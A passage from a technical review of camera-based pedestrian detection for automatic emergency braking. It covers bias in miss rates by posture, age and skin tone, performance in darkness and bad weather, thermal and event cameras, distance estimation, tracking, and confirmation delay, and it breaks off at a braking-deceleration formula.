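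Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep both boxes but leave more duplicates, which count as false positives. Neither setting works everywhere, because two boxes with an overlap of 0.6 usually mark one person on an empty pavement but may well mark two in a crowd. Soft non-maximum suppression lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it, so a confident second detection can survive. Other methods use a loss that pushes the boxes of neighbouring people apart, or vary the limit with the density of the crowd. DETR-type detectors do not use non-maximum suppression.

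A deleted box is often harmless for emergency braking, because the car has to stop for the other person anyway. But if the child runs ahead of the adult, the tracker has no earlier positions for the child and needs several more images to estimate the child's speed.

### Posture and mobility aids

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also compared people in different postures. On average, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25, with these differences between groups:

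| Missed more often | Missed less often | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| Arms straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |

Both disadvantages affect people whom a braking system needs to find, because someone crossing in front of a car appears from the side and someone waiting at the kerb usually has their legs together. All the differences were statistically significant, but in such a large sample even small differences are. Measured by Cohen's *h*, an effect size that does not depend on sample size, they ranged from 0.07 to 0.16, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. The differences were in the same direction among people who appeared over 110 pixels tall, so distance alone does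 not explain them.

Differences between detectors were much larger. Cascade R-CNN, which had been trained on more varied images, missed 5.6% of pedestrians at this threshold, and its miss rate varied least with posture. MGAN, a detector designed for hidden pedestrians, missed 41.9%. This difference is partly because detectors use the confidence scale differently, and the study did not compare them at equal numbers of false positives.

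None of these results covers wheelchair users as a group, and the EuroCity Persons benchmark ignores anyone who is sitting. In their review, Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe users of mobility aids as understudied and point out that a wheelchair user's low outline can cause detectors to miss them or confuse them with small vehicles and fixed obstacles. Because images of such people are scarce, one response is to use a detector that accepts a written description of what to find. The review reports that one such detector, Grounding DINO, has identified wheelchair users without special training. A carmaker would need to know the method's miss rate before relying on it, and success on some images does not establish that rate.

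### Age, sex and skin tone

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, a collection of American driving images. Two annotators labelled the apparent sex and age of clearly visible people at least 50 pixels tall. The final version of the study, from 2025, gives these average miss rates:

| Group | People | Miss rate |
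|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.3% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.5% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% |

Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap was also present in daylight, when detectors missed 41.3% of children and 18.8% of adults. The ratio was greater for the most accurate detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, which missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults.

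Size probably explains much of this. Children appear smaller in the image, and Li and colleagues found that the people whom detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. The gap between children and adults remained when they repeated the test with as few as a fifth of the adults, so the unequal group sizes in the test did not cause it. They did not compare children with adults of the same pixel height, so it is unclear whether the detectors also have trouble with children's proportions or movements. A sharper camera would help detectors find small figures, while more training pictures of children would help if their proportions or movements are also a problem.

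By day, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate, 17.2% and 17.3%. At night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Li and colleagues did not establish what caused the difference at night.

The evidence conflicts on whether detectors perform worse for pedestrians with darker skin. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had online workers sort pedestrians in the BDD100K dataset into lighter and darker skin types, but labelled the validation images themselves. Their detectors' average precision was 4 to 10 percentage points lower for darker-skinned people, and neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, which may have contributed.

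The validation set had only 387 people in the lighter group and 100 in the darker one. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their estimate for the darker group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 people in the lighter group and 4,000 in the darker one. They had more confidence in the result because it recurred across models, training settings and the larger training set. Average precision also depends on false positives, so a lower value does not necessarily mean that the detector missed more people.

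Li and colleagues measured misses directly, using the 3,513 skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues' training set, and found no overall disadvantage for darker-skinned people. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed a significantly larger share of lighter-skinned people, by 2 to 4 percentage points. An early version of the study had reported a disadvantage for darker skin, so older accounts of it are out of date. The smaller group had 789 people, so if a detector missed about 30% of each group, a gap would have to be roughly 3.6 points to be statistically significant. A large disadvantage for darker-skinned people is therefore unlikely with these detectors, but the study cannot rule out a small one.

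## Detection in darkness, rain, fog and glare

At night a camera receives little light from a pedestrian, and rain, fog and dirt scatter some of that light. Detectors trained on daylight images miss reasonably visible people two to three times as often at night as by day. Training on night images removes much of the difference. Thermal and event cameras can detect people who barely show up in ordinary camera images, but they add hardware and have their own weaknesses.

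### Noise and motion blur

A camera pixel counts the electrons that incoming light releases. The count varies randomly even under constant light, typically by √*N* around an average of *N*. The electronics add some read noise *r*, so

signal-to-noise ratio = *N* / √(*N* + *r*²)

In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, Feng and Zhou (2026) analysed car recordings in which low-light images were typically 6.7 stops darker than well-lit ones. Each stop halves the light, so this is a factor of about 100. Suppose that by day a pixel on the road collects 2,000 electrons and a pixel on a dark coat collects 1,600. With read noise of 5 electrons, the total noise is about 45, so the difference of 400 stands out. With a hundredth of the light, the pixels collect 20 and 16 electrons, and the difference of 4 is smaller than the noise of almost 7.

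Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise tenfold, so a pedestrian who covers many pixels can remain detectable even when the individual pixels are unreliable. A distant pedestrian covers too few pixels for averaging to help much.

The camera can compensate by raising its gain, which amplifies signal and noise together, or by lengthening the exposure, which blurs anything that moves:

blur in pixels ≈ focal length × sideways speed × exposure time / distance

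With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 30 milliseconds, a person walking across the road 11 m away blurs over about 4 pixels. Their swinging leg blurs more because it moves faster. If the car is turning at 20° a second, the whole image blurs by about 10 pixels. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced its camera's rate from 10 images a second by day to 6 at night to allow longer exposures, and used a driving speed of about 9 mph (14 km/h) to avoid blur, which a car in ordinary traffic cannot do.

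To isolate the effect of light, Feng and Zhou digitally darkened bright recordings and ran a detector on them. When the recordings were darkened by three stops, with gain compensating, the detector kept 87% of its original average precision for all road users. It kept 36% at six stops and 18% at seven. The loss was smaller in real recordings, where average precision in low light was 54% of that in good light, probably because streets have lamps and headlights and the camera could expose for longer.

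### Low beams and oncoming lights

Low beams concentrate their light below a sharp upper edge, the cut-off, which slopes down so the lamps do not dazzle oncoming drivers. If the lamps are 0.7 m above a level road and the cut-off drops by 1 cm per metre, it is 59 cm above the road at a distance of 11 m, 48 cm at 22 m and 34 cm at 36 m. A car travelling at 40, 60 or 80 km/h must act at roughly these respective distances, so at 80 km/h the strong part of the beam reaches only as high as a pedestrian's shins. The cut-off is usually higher on the kerb side, which leaves someone crossing from the other side of the road with less light.

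The light that headlights cast on a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance, and so does the pedestrian's area in the image. Where headlights are the only light, the total light that the camera receives from the pedestrian therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the distance cuts it to one sixteenth. Street lamps help greatly because the light they cast on a pedestrian does not depend on how far away the car is.

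Too much light can also hide a pedestrian. Oncoming headlights drive some pixels to their maximum value, and the lens and windscreen scatter some of the light across the image around them. The scattered light adds the same brightness to a pedestrian and the background, which reduces the contrast between them. Feng and Zhou put the dynamic range of an ordinary camera at about 60 decibels, so the brightest level it can record is 1,000 times the dimmest. Automotive cameras often extend this range by combining exposures of different lengths, but movement between the exposures can create false edges.

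A car's own headlights may make nearby pedestrians harder to detect. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), Braun, Krebs and colleagues report that at night their detector found a smaller share of people closer than 8 m than of those somewhat farther away. They suggest that headlights lit the lower body so brightly that it was harder to recognise. A car at 30 km/h can stop within 8 m on a dry road, so these detections matter in slow traffic.

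### Night images and night scores

Most labelled street images show daylight. Even EuroCity Persons has only 7,118 night images, against 40,219 day images. To measure the effect, Braun and colleagues trained the same Faster R-CNN detector on day images, night images or a mixture, keeping the training sets the same size and other conditions similar. The table shows log-average miss rates on the reasonable subset.

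| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 14.5% | 33.4% |
| Night | 21.3% | 18.6% |
| Day and night | 14.6% | 23.1% |

The detector trained on daytime images had a miss rate 19 percentage points higher at night. Training on night images instead removed 15 of those points. The remaining 4 points are a rough measure of how much harder night images inherently are. Training on a mix of day and night images worked less well at night than training on night images alone, probably because the mix contained fewer night images.

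The EuroCity Persons benchmark is now closed. Eurocity Persons Dataset's *Detection benchmark* preserves the final standings, with 19 entries for day and only 6 for night. Four methods appear in both lists under the same name:

| Method | Reasonable, day | Reasonable, night | All, day | All, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNet with cascade | 4.2% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Pedestrian2 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 14.0% |
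| SPNet with feature pyramid | 5.5% | 9.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.1% | 20.1% | 25.1% | 35.8% |

These scores show that good methods can come close to their daytime results on lit city streets at night. The benchmark provides separate training images for day and night, so the scores do not measure how a detector trained only on daytime images performs in darkness.

For two methods, the score for all pedestrians was better at night than by day. One possible reason is that annotators can only label people they can make out. They marked doubtful figures, very small ones and inseparable groups as ignore regions. There are 57 ignore regions for every 100 labelled pedestrians at night, compared with 41 by day. Someone in dark clothes beyond the headlights may have no label, and a detector's failure to find them is then not counted as a miss. Night benchmarks therefore probably understate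 how many people a camera system misses.

The NightOwls dataset (Neumann and colleagues, 2019) contains only images from night and dawn. It has 279,000 images from seven cities in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with 42,000 labelled pedestrians, according to the survey *Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions* (2024). Log-average miss rates on its reasonable subset have fallen from 51.7% for aggregated channel features to 39.7% for Checkerboards and 20.0% for an unadapted Faster R-CNN, according to *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning* (2024). Checkerboards' miss rate was 18.5% on the daytime Caltech dataset, though the two datasets differ in more than lighting.

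The same paper presents a detector that scores 13.6%. It estimates how likely each part of the image is to show a pedestrian, then calculates how strongly each feature map responds to likely pedestrians and to the background. Subtracting one response from the other weakens the maps that respond to both. Without the background estimate, the detector scores 15.0%. For partly hidden people, the full detector still scores 46.9%.

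In the tests by Li and colleagues, detectors missed children more often than adults, and the gap in miss rate widened from 22.5 percentage points by day to 25.5 at night.

Researchers who study pedestrian movement have even less night footage. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) assembled dashcam recordings from six cities because existing models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross had been trained mainly on daytime scenes.

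### Making night images from daytime ones

Labelling night images is expensive, but researchers can make synthetic ones. *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation* (2020) inserted computer-generated people into real night scenes without people. A classifier trained on 5,000 of these synthetic people and no real ones missed 76% of the pedestrians in NightOwls test windows at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding all 12,000 available real examples to the training data lowered this to 48%.

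A newer approach turns an entire daytime image into a night image and reuses its labels. The people must therefore stay exactly where they were. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection*, adapted an existing image generator, SDXL-Turbo, for this purpose. They call their version Contrastive-SDXL. It minimises a sum of four penalties:

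*L* = *L*(content) + 0.5 *L*(pedestrians) + 0.1 *L*(identity) + 0.01 *L*(night)

- The content penalty compares small patches before and after the change. It uses DINOv2, a separate network that describes what a patch contains, and rises if a patch no longer resembles the original at the same position.
- For the pedestrian penalty, a fixed YOLO detector examines the new image. The penalty rises if the detector does not find people inside the original boxes.
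- The identity penalty applies when the input is already a night image, which the generator should leave unchanged.
- The night penalty comes from a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real night ones.

George and colleagues converted 4,266 labelled daytime images from EuroCity Persons and used the converted images to further train two detectors already trained on daytime images, Pedestron (a Cascade R-CNN with HRNet) and YOLO26. They tested the detectors on real night images. The table gives the log-average miss rates, which they rounded to whole percentages.

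| Further training | Pedestron, all | Pedestron, reasonable | YOLO26, all | YOLO26, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 11% | 19% | 10% |
| InstructPix2Pix images | 37% | 28% | 29% | 18% |
| CycleGAN-Turbo images | 21% | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Contrastive-SDXL images | 16% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Contrastive-SDXL and about 210 real night images | 15% | 8% | 17% | 9% |
| Contrastive-SDXL and about 850 real night images | 14% | 8% | – | – |
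| 4,000 real night images | 14% | 7% | 16% | 7% |

By day, both detectors scored 4% on the reasonable subset. On all pedestrians, Pedestron scored 14% and YOLO26 scored 15%. The synthetic images lowered Pedestron's night score for all pedestrians from 20% to 16%, two-thirds of the improvement that real night images gave. YOLO26 improved only from 19% to 18%, one-third of the improvement from real images. Because these scores are rounded to whole points, YOLO26's true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points.

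Training on images from the two rival generators, CycleGAN-Turbo and InstructPix2Pix, made both detectors worse. CycleGAN-Turbo often made pictures so dark that pedestrians lost their detail, and InstructPix2Pix introduced distortions. A generated scene that looks like night can still mislead a detector in training if the area labelled "person" no longer contains a recognisable person. When George and colleagues removed the pedestrian penalty from their own method, YOLO26 scored 19.8%, worse than with no further training. Pedestron's overall score did not change.

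The comparison favours Contrastive-SDXL, however, because George and colleagues trained it on night images from EuroCity Persons but used the other methods with their default settings. Contrastive-SDXL also needs real night images, although they do not have to be labelled. The study did not test 850 real images without synthetic ones. Adding that many real images to the CycleGAN-Turbo set lowered Pedestron's score from 21% to 16%, so a small number of real night images may account for much of the benefit in the mixed sets.

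The pedestrian penalty favors images in which an existing detector can still find everyone. The synthetic set therefore probably contains few people who are almost invisible, and those are the people a braking system most needs to get better at detecting.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that warm objects emit. It needs no headlights, and oncoming headlights do not dazzle it. A person usually appears bright against a cool road, whatever the colour of their clothes.

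Two datasets pair thermal images with ordinary ones. KAIST, which Soonmin Hwang and others published in 2015, has about 95,000 pairs taken from a car by day and night. Adding thermal data to a detector based on aggregated channel features reduced its average miss rate by 15%. LLVIP, from 2021, has 15,488 pairs from surveillance cameras, mostly in very dark scenes. Its annotators drew boxes around people in the thermal images and copied the boxes to the ordinary ones, so the labels include pedestrians the annotators could not have seen in the ordinary images alone. A detector for cars still needs other images, because surveillance cameras view streets from a different angle than cameras on cars.

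Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026) automated this labelling in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*. They drove around Helsinki and Espoo for 60 hours with a thermal camera and an ordinary camera side by side on the roof. A detector trained on thermal images found the people, and a program copied its boxes to the ordinary images. The program discarded any image with a high-confidence detection shorter than a minimum height, because an unlabelled person would have trained the new detector to treat people as background.

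The resulting set had 51,483 images. Training the detector YOLOv11 on them lowered its log-average miss rate on hand-labelled night images from 81.5% to 75.0%. The improved detector needs only an ordinary camera in the car, because the thermal camera is used only to collect data. Training on 441 hand-labelled images instead of the automatically labelled ones raised the miss rate to 83.2%, but the manual set was so much smaller that this is little evidence about the quality of the automatic labels.

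Even the improved detector missed most people. The people in the test images were often far away, which partly explains why the scores are so much worse than on EuroCity Persons. The two cameras also stood slightly apart, so their images aligned precisely only at a distance of 20 m, and their exposures could differ in time by up to 10 milliseconds. The improved detector found more people than the original, but in most of the versions tested it placed its boxes less accurately.

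Thermal cameras on the car would remove the need to copy labels, but they have to be mounted outside because windscreen glass blocks long-wave infrared. There they are exposed to dirt, stones and water. Their images usually have fewer pixels than those of ordinary cameras. The contrast between a person and the background can also disappear on a hot day, when the road can be as warm as a person, or when thick or wet clothing hides body heat.

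Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes braking tests that the company ran with the testing firm VSI Labs. Its prototype, which combined a thermal camera with other sensors, was the only system to pass every night run, while several 2024 production cars also passed every daytime run. The dummies were heated to resemble people. The result is physically plausible, but it comes from a company that sells thermal cameras. The prototype also did not have to avoid false alarms over millions of miles, as a production system must.

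### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera independently sends a signal when the logarithm of its brightness changes by more than a set amount. Because the logarithm tracks relative change, a leg moving across a dark road can produce a signal similar to one in daylight. The camera has no fixed exposure to cause blur, and its dynamic range exceeds 120 decibels, or a million to one.

Feng and Zhou compared ordinary cameras with event cameras on PEOD, a set of driving recordings in which both recorded through the same optics from behind a windscreen. They ran YOLOv8 on the ordinary images and EvRT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on the event data. A frame counted as low light if at least 95% of its pixels were nearly black.

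In low light, the event detector found 69% of people and the detector using ordinary images found 38%. For people covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, the rates were 30% and 3%. The event detector found 2,478 people that the ordinary one missed, and missed 143 that the ordinary one found. Combining the boxes from both detectors raised the low-light rate only to 70%. It helped more in good light, where the combination found 61% of people, compared with 50% for the event detector and 47% for the ordinary one.

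Several features of the test favour the event camera:

- In poor light, annotators drew the boxes on images reconstructed from events. Anyone visible only to the ordinary camera could be missing from the labels.
- A beam splitter sent half the light to each camera, which in darkness hurts an ordinary camera most.
- Training of the ordinary detector stopped at a five-hour limit.
- The comparison used the same confidence threshold for both detectors, although the ordinary one gives lower scores to correct detections.

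Average precision, which does not depend on one threshold, was still higher for events in low light, at 27.6% against 23.0%. Events therefore probably have a real advantage, but it may be smaller than the gap between 69% and 38% suggests.

False alarms are a more serious problem for braking. Across all kinds of road user, only 22% of the event detector's boxes with a confidence of at least 0.1 were correct, compared with 78% of the ordinary detector's. A higher threshold would remove many false boxes, but also some of the additional people found.

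Event cameras also need movement. In the recordings, the car's own motion made even stationary objects produce events, but a stopped car facing a motionless pedestrian would receive almost none. Darkness reduces the number of real events, while random noise continues. On brighter recordings, removing 70% of events cut average precision from 42.7% to 29.9%. Adding a little noise to the full recording cut it to 38.4%, but doing both cut it to 13.9%. Flickering street lamps can add noise of this kind. The ordinary camera had slightly higher average precision for detecting people in good light, so an event camera would supplement it rather than replace it.

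### Image enhancement

Enhancement software brightens a dark image before the detector processes it. Developers can add the software to an existing detector without a new sensor, but it adds computing time and cannot recover details that the camera never recorded.

Wang and colleagues tested six methods on DarkDriving, which contains 9,538 pairs of day and night images. An automated car drove the same routes on a closed test field by day and by night, so the images in each pair match to within centimetres. The labels cover only cars, so the results may not carry over to pedestrians.

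A detector trained on everyday photographs had an average precision of 31.6% for cars on the unprocessed night images. Of the six methods for enhancing the images, SNR-Aware raised this to 36.3% and the other five lowered it, in one case to 16.1%. Images that look clearer to a person can therefore be worse for a detector, for instance if the software smooths away edges or invents detail.

SNR-Aware did far better with a detector trained on DarkDriving's own daytime images, raising average precision from 16.6% to 55.0%. But Wang and colleagues split the images from each drive at random between training and testing, so the software was tested on almost the same views it had been trained on. On night images from nuScenes, a dataset from public roads, SNR-Aware raised average precision from 13.4% to 14.8% for a detector that estimates positions in three dimensions, and from 43.5% to 48.1% for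 one that also used radar. These smaller gains better indicate how much enhancement would help on an unfamiliar street.

### How weather degrades the image

Fog replaces part of the light from a pedestrian with light scattered by water droplets. If *J* is the brightness without fog, *A* the brightness of the fog and *d* the distance, the camera records

*I* = *J* e^(−*βd*) + *A* (1 − e^(−*βd*))

The constant *β* describes the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, which makes *β* about 3 divided by the visibility. A car must act 22 m from a pedestrian at 60 km/h and 54 m away at 100 km/h. When visibility is 200 m, the pedestrian keeps 72% of their contrast at 22 m and 44% at 54 m. When visibility is 50 m, they keep 27% and 4%. Slowing down therefore gives the camera more contrast at the distance where the car must act,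 and also makes braking easier. At night, the fog also scatters the car's own headlight beams back into the camera.

Thermal cameras see farther than ordinary ones in some fog, and Teledyne FLIR advertises that its cameras can see through most fog. But dense fog scatters thermal radiation too, because fog droplets can be as large as the wavelengths these cameras use, about a hundredth of a millimetre.

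Falling raindrops leave bright streaks in the image, and drops on the windscreen bend light and blur whatever lies behind them. The wiper briefly covers part of the view. A wet road reflects lamps as long bright stripes, and umbrellas and hoods hide the outline of the head and shoulders. Rain also reduces tyre grip, so the system must recognise the pedestrian earlier.

Snowflakes close to the camera appear as large pale spots, and snow can cover the glass completely. Snow on the ground makes dark clothes easier to see and white ones harder, and it brightens a street at night by reflecting lamplight. Thick winter clothing changes a pedestrian's outline.

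A low sun saturates part of the image and turns people in front of it into dark silhouettes. Dirt on the windscreen makes this worse by scattering sunlight across the image. Each speck is so close to the lens that it appears as a wide blur. The blur stays in the same place in every image, so a tracker cannot fill in the missing detections as it can when a raindrop briefly hides someone.

### Real and simulated weather

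Researchers have published far fewer measurements of how many pedestrians detectors miss in heavy rain, fog or snow than at night. The EuroCity Persons dataset includes wet streets but no heavy rain or snowfall. Fewer people are also outside in the rain. Rainy Leipzig had 1.8 pedestrians per image, the fewest of any city in the dataset, compared with 9.5 in Lyon. Researchers must therefore drive much farther in the rain to record the same number of people.

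Some datasets focus on bad weather. ACDC (Christos Sakaridis and others, 2021) has 4,006 images of fog, rain, snow and night, each with a matching image of the same place in normal conditions. It is mainly used to measure how well a program labels every pixel, and those scores do not directly show how many pedestrians a detector would miss. Seeing Through Fog (Mario Bijelic and others, 2020) combines more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with recordings from a fog chamber. Its camera, radar and laser measurements let researchers compare how each sensor degrades.

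Feng and Zhou report how well cameras detected people on real roads in strong light. The ordinary camera's average precision was 23.0% in well-lit images and 18.4% in overexposed ones. The event camera's fell from 21.4% to 9.7%, despite its greater dynamic range. The well-lit and overexposed images came from different scenes, which may explain part of the loss. Most of the overexposed images showed a bright sky, lamps or a tunnel exit, with objects still visible, so the results don't show how well either camera works when the sun shines straight into the lens.

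Simulation lets researchers test a detector on the same scene with and without fog, so any change in its results comes from the fog. A program can apply the fog formula to a clear image if it knows the distance of every point. In 2019 Claudio Michaelis and others added computer-generated fog, snow, blur, noise and other disturbances to existing images. The performance of standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of its original level. Those figures cover many kinds of object and include some disturbances unrelated to weather.

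Tests with simulated weather can show which disturbances a detector tolerates and whether new training helps. Because the results depend on how strong the researchers made the effect, they do not establish how often the detector will miss people in real weather. Simple simulations also leave out wet clothes, umbrellas, reflections on the road and changes in the camera's exposure. A detector that has learned to ignore artificial streaks can still fail when a real drop sits in front of the lens.

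### Braking in simulated rain

In 2021 AAA tested automatic emergency braking on four cars while a nozzle sprayed water over the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain. The target was a stationary car, not a pedestrian. The test cars hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% of runs at 35 mph (56 km/h). AAA also tried a windscreen soiled with imitation insects and dirt, which made little difference.

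The spray reproduced the camera's view through a wet windscreen, but not rain along the whole line of sight or spray from other vehicles. The test also cannot provide a collision rate for pedestrians. A person is smaller than a car and reflects radar much more weakly, so a system that relies on radar when water obscures the camera would probably have more difficulty detecting a pedestrian than a car.

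## From a detected pedestrian to a braking decision

A detector's box shows where a pedestrian is in the image. Before braking, the system must also work out how far away the person is, where they are heading and whether the box is a mistake. This takes more images or another sensor, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

### Distance from a single camera

On a flat road, the height of a person's feet in the image gives their distance. Suppose a camera at height *H* points parallel to the road, and the feet appear *y* pixels below the horizon. The line from the camera to the feet drops by *H* over the distance *Z*. By similar triangles, *y*/*f* = *H*/*Z*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, so

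*Z* = *f* × *H* / *y*

If the camera is 1.2 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person whose feet appear 60 pixels below the horizon is 20 m away.

The formula works only if the system has the correct position of the horizon in the image. A bump or hard braking tilts the car, and a tilt of half a degree shifts the image by about 8.7 pixels. Without a correction, the estimated distance to the same person becomes 17.5 m or 23.4 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. A car at 60 km/h has to start braking when a pedestrian is 22 m away. If the tilt makes a person at 19 m appear to be at 22 m, the car brakes 3 m too late and hits them at about 27 km/h.

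A one-pixel error changes the estimate by roughly *Z*²/(*f* × *H*), which is 0.3 m at a distance of 20 m and 1.3 m at 40 m. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026) derived the same quadratic growth for fixed monitoring cameras in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*.

*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a Mobileye patent application (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), describes several remedies. The system estimates the horizon from the point where lane markings converge, from the movement of points on the road and from measured changes in tilt, then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. It also uses the pedestrian's height, which stays roughly constant while their width changes with every step and turn. The system averages the height over several images and uses it in the pinhole formula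 to calculate the distance. It does not average the distance itself, because that changes as the car approaches.

A system that has just found someone has no such average and must assume a typical height. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) uses 1.83 m, the median for fully visible people in the KITTI dataset. With that assumption, the system would place a 1.2 m tall child who is 20 m away at 30.5 m, which would delay braking. *MonoLoco* (2019) treats the uncertainty about height as a basic limit on single-camera methods. Estimating distance from the feet avoids this problem, but parked cars often hide the feet.

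Neural networks can also learn to estimate the distance of every pixel. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) tested one such network, MonoDepth, on images cropped at different heights to imitate a tilting camera. The network's depth map reflected only about 71% of the tilt, so its estimated distances to obstacles shifted. Newer networks may correct for tilt better.

*Occlusion for Free* combines a learned depth estimate with one based on the person's height. If a parked car hides someone's legs, the depth network measures the distance to the car, but the detector's box usually still covers the person's full height, so the height-based estimate gives the distance to the person. The system infers from the difference that something is in front of the person. This fails for some low-confidence boxes that cover only the visible part of the body.

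Stereo cameras can measure distance without assuming a flat road or a known pedestrian height. With cameras 25 cm apart and the same focal length, a person 20 m away shifts by 12.5 pixels between the two images. A matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance by 0.4 m, or by 1.6 m for a person 40 m away. The cameras must stay precisely aligned. Radar works in darkness as well as in daylight, but it measures direction less precisely than a camera.

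A single camera can estimate the time to collision without knowing the distance:

time to collision = box height / growth in box height per second

When a car approaches at 40 km/h, a 1.8 m person 22 m away is 82 pixels tall in the image. At 20 images a second, that height grows by about 2 pixels from one image to the next. An error of one pixel would badly distort a single comparison, so this method also needs several images.

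### Linking detections over time

To estimate a pedestrian's position and speed from successive boxes, most trackers use some form of Kalman filter, which repeats two steps for every image. It first predicts where the person should be now:

predicted position = last position + speed × elapsed time

It then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new position = predicted position + *K* × (measured position − predicted position)

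The gain *K* is *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a pedestrian is 2.0 m from the car's centre line, the detector puts them at 1.8 m, and the measurement has three times the variance of the prediction. *K* is then 0.25 and the updated estimate is 1.95 m. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way.

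The tracker has to match new boxes to existing tracks. A common method pairs each track's predicted box with the new box that overlaps it most. If two people pass each other, the tracker can swap their tracks and assign each person the other's direction.

Most trackers, like PROTECTOR's, confirm a track only after several detections and keep it through short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

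### The cost of waiting for confirmation

The log-average miss rate is computed over a range of false-positive levels, the middle of which is 0.1 false positives per image. At 20 images a second, a detector at that level produces 7,200 false boxes an hour, so a single detection cannot be enough to trigger the brakes.

Confirmation would remove almost all of these boxes if they appeared at random. If each could fall in any of 100 separate places in the image, three in a row would occur in the same place about once in 140 hours. But a lamp post that resembles a person in one image usually resembles one in the next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that followed a non-existent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds, which waiting for three or even thirty images would not have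 removed.

Waiting for three more images takes 150 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m. If the detector first found the person when the car had just enough room to stop, this delay would make the car hit them at about 20 km/h. Missed detections lengthen the wait. A detector that misses the person in 20% of images at random needs 4.8 images on average to produce three detections in a row. Requiring three detections in any five consecutive images allows for some misses but also confirms more false tracks.

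Some detectors combine several images inside the network, which can cause a similar delay. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) tested one in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*. It raised average precision from 64.2% to 67.5%, but its confidence built up gradually, so the delay before it first detected an object rose from 9.0 to 10.2 images, averaged over several false positive rates.

### Why misses come in runs

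The miss rate per image is not enough to calculate the chance that a detector misses someone throughout a car's approach. If a detector missed each person in 20% of images, independently each time, it would miss the same person in 20 consecutive images about once in 100 trillion approaches. If instead it never detected 2% of people and missed the others in 18.4% of images, its miss rate per image would still be 20%, but it would miss at least one person in 50 for the whole approach.

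A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image is more likely to miss them in the next, because the cause, such as a dark coat or a parked car hiding their legs, often persists. Mao and colleagues measured this effect on 666 appearances of animals and vehicles in video. They fitted a constant detection probability to each detector's average delay and calculated what percentage of objects would remain undetected after 100 images if misses were independent. The calculated figure for R-FCN was 5.3%, but the actual figure was 10.2%. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. The objects that took longest to detect had very low resolution or were largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

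The videos contained no pedestrians, so these percentages do not apply to pedestrian detection in cars. But the same causes affect it, and in some of AAA's track runs the car never reacted to the dummy. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, therefore requires a separate step linking errors in single images to the dangerous sequences they form.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) simulated missed detections with Apollo, an open-source automated driving program. The simulation hid a vehicle ahead from Apollo for intervals of varying length. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until Apollo detected the vehicle in about 75% of images. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with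 a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

Their simulations of a pedestrian crossing the road gave a different result. The program detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes lost the track and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per image, the program could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that they would enter the car's path and did not brake. Random errors in position of up to 12% of the distance had little effect on safety. Such errors partly cancel out over several images, unlike a steady error from a tilted camera.

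### When to brake

One way to set a braking threshold is to calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the person. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives

required deceleration = *v*² / (2 × (*d* − *v* × *t*))

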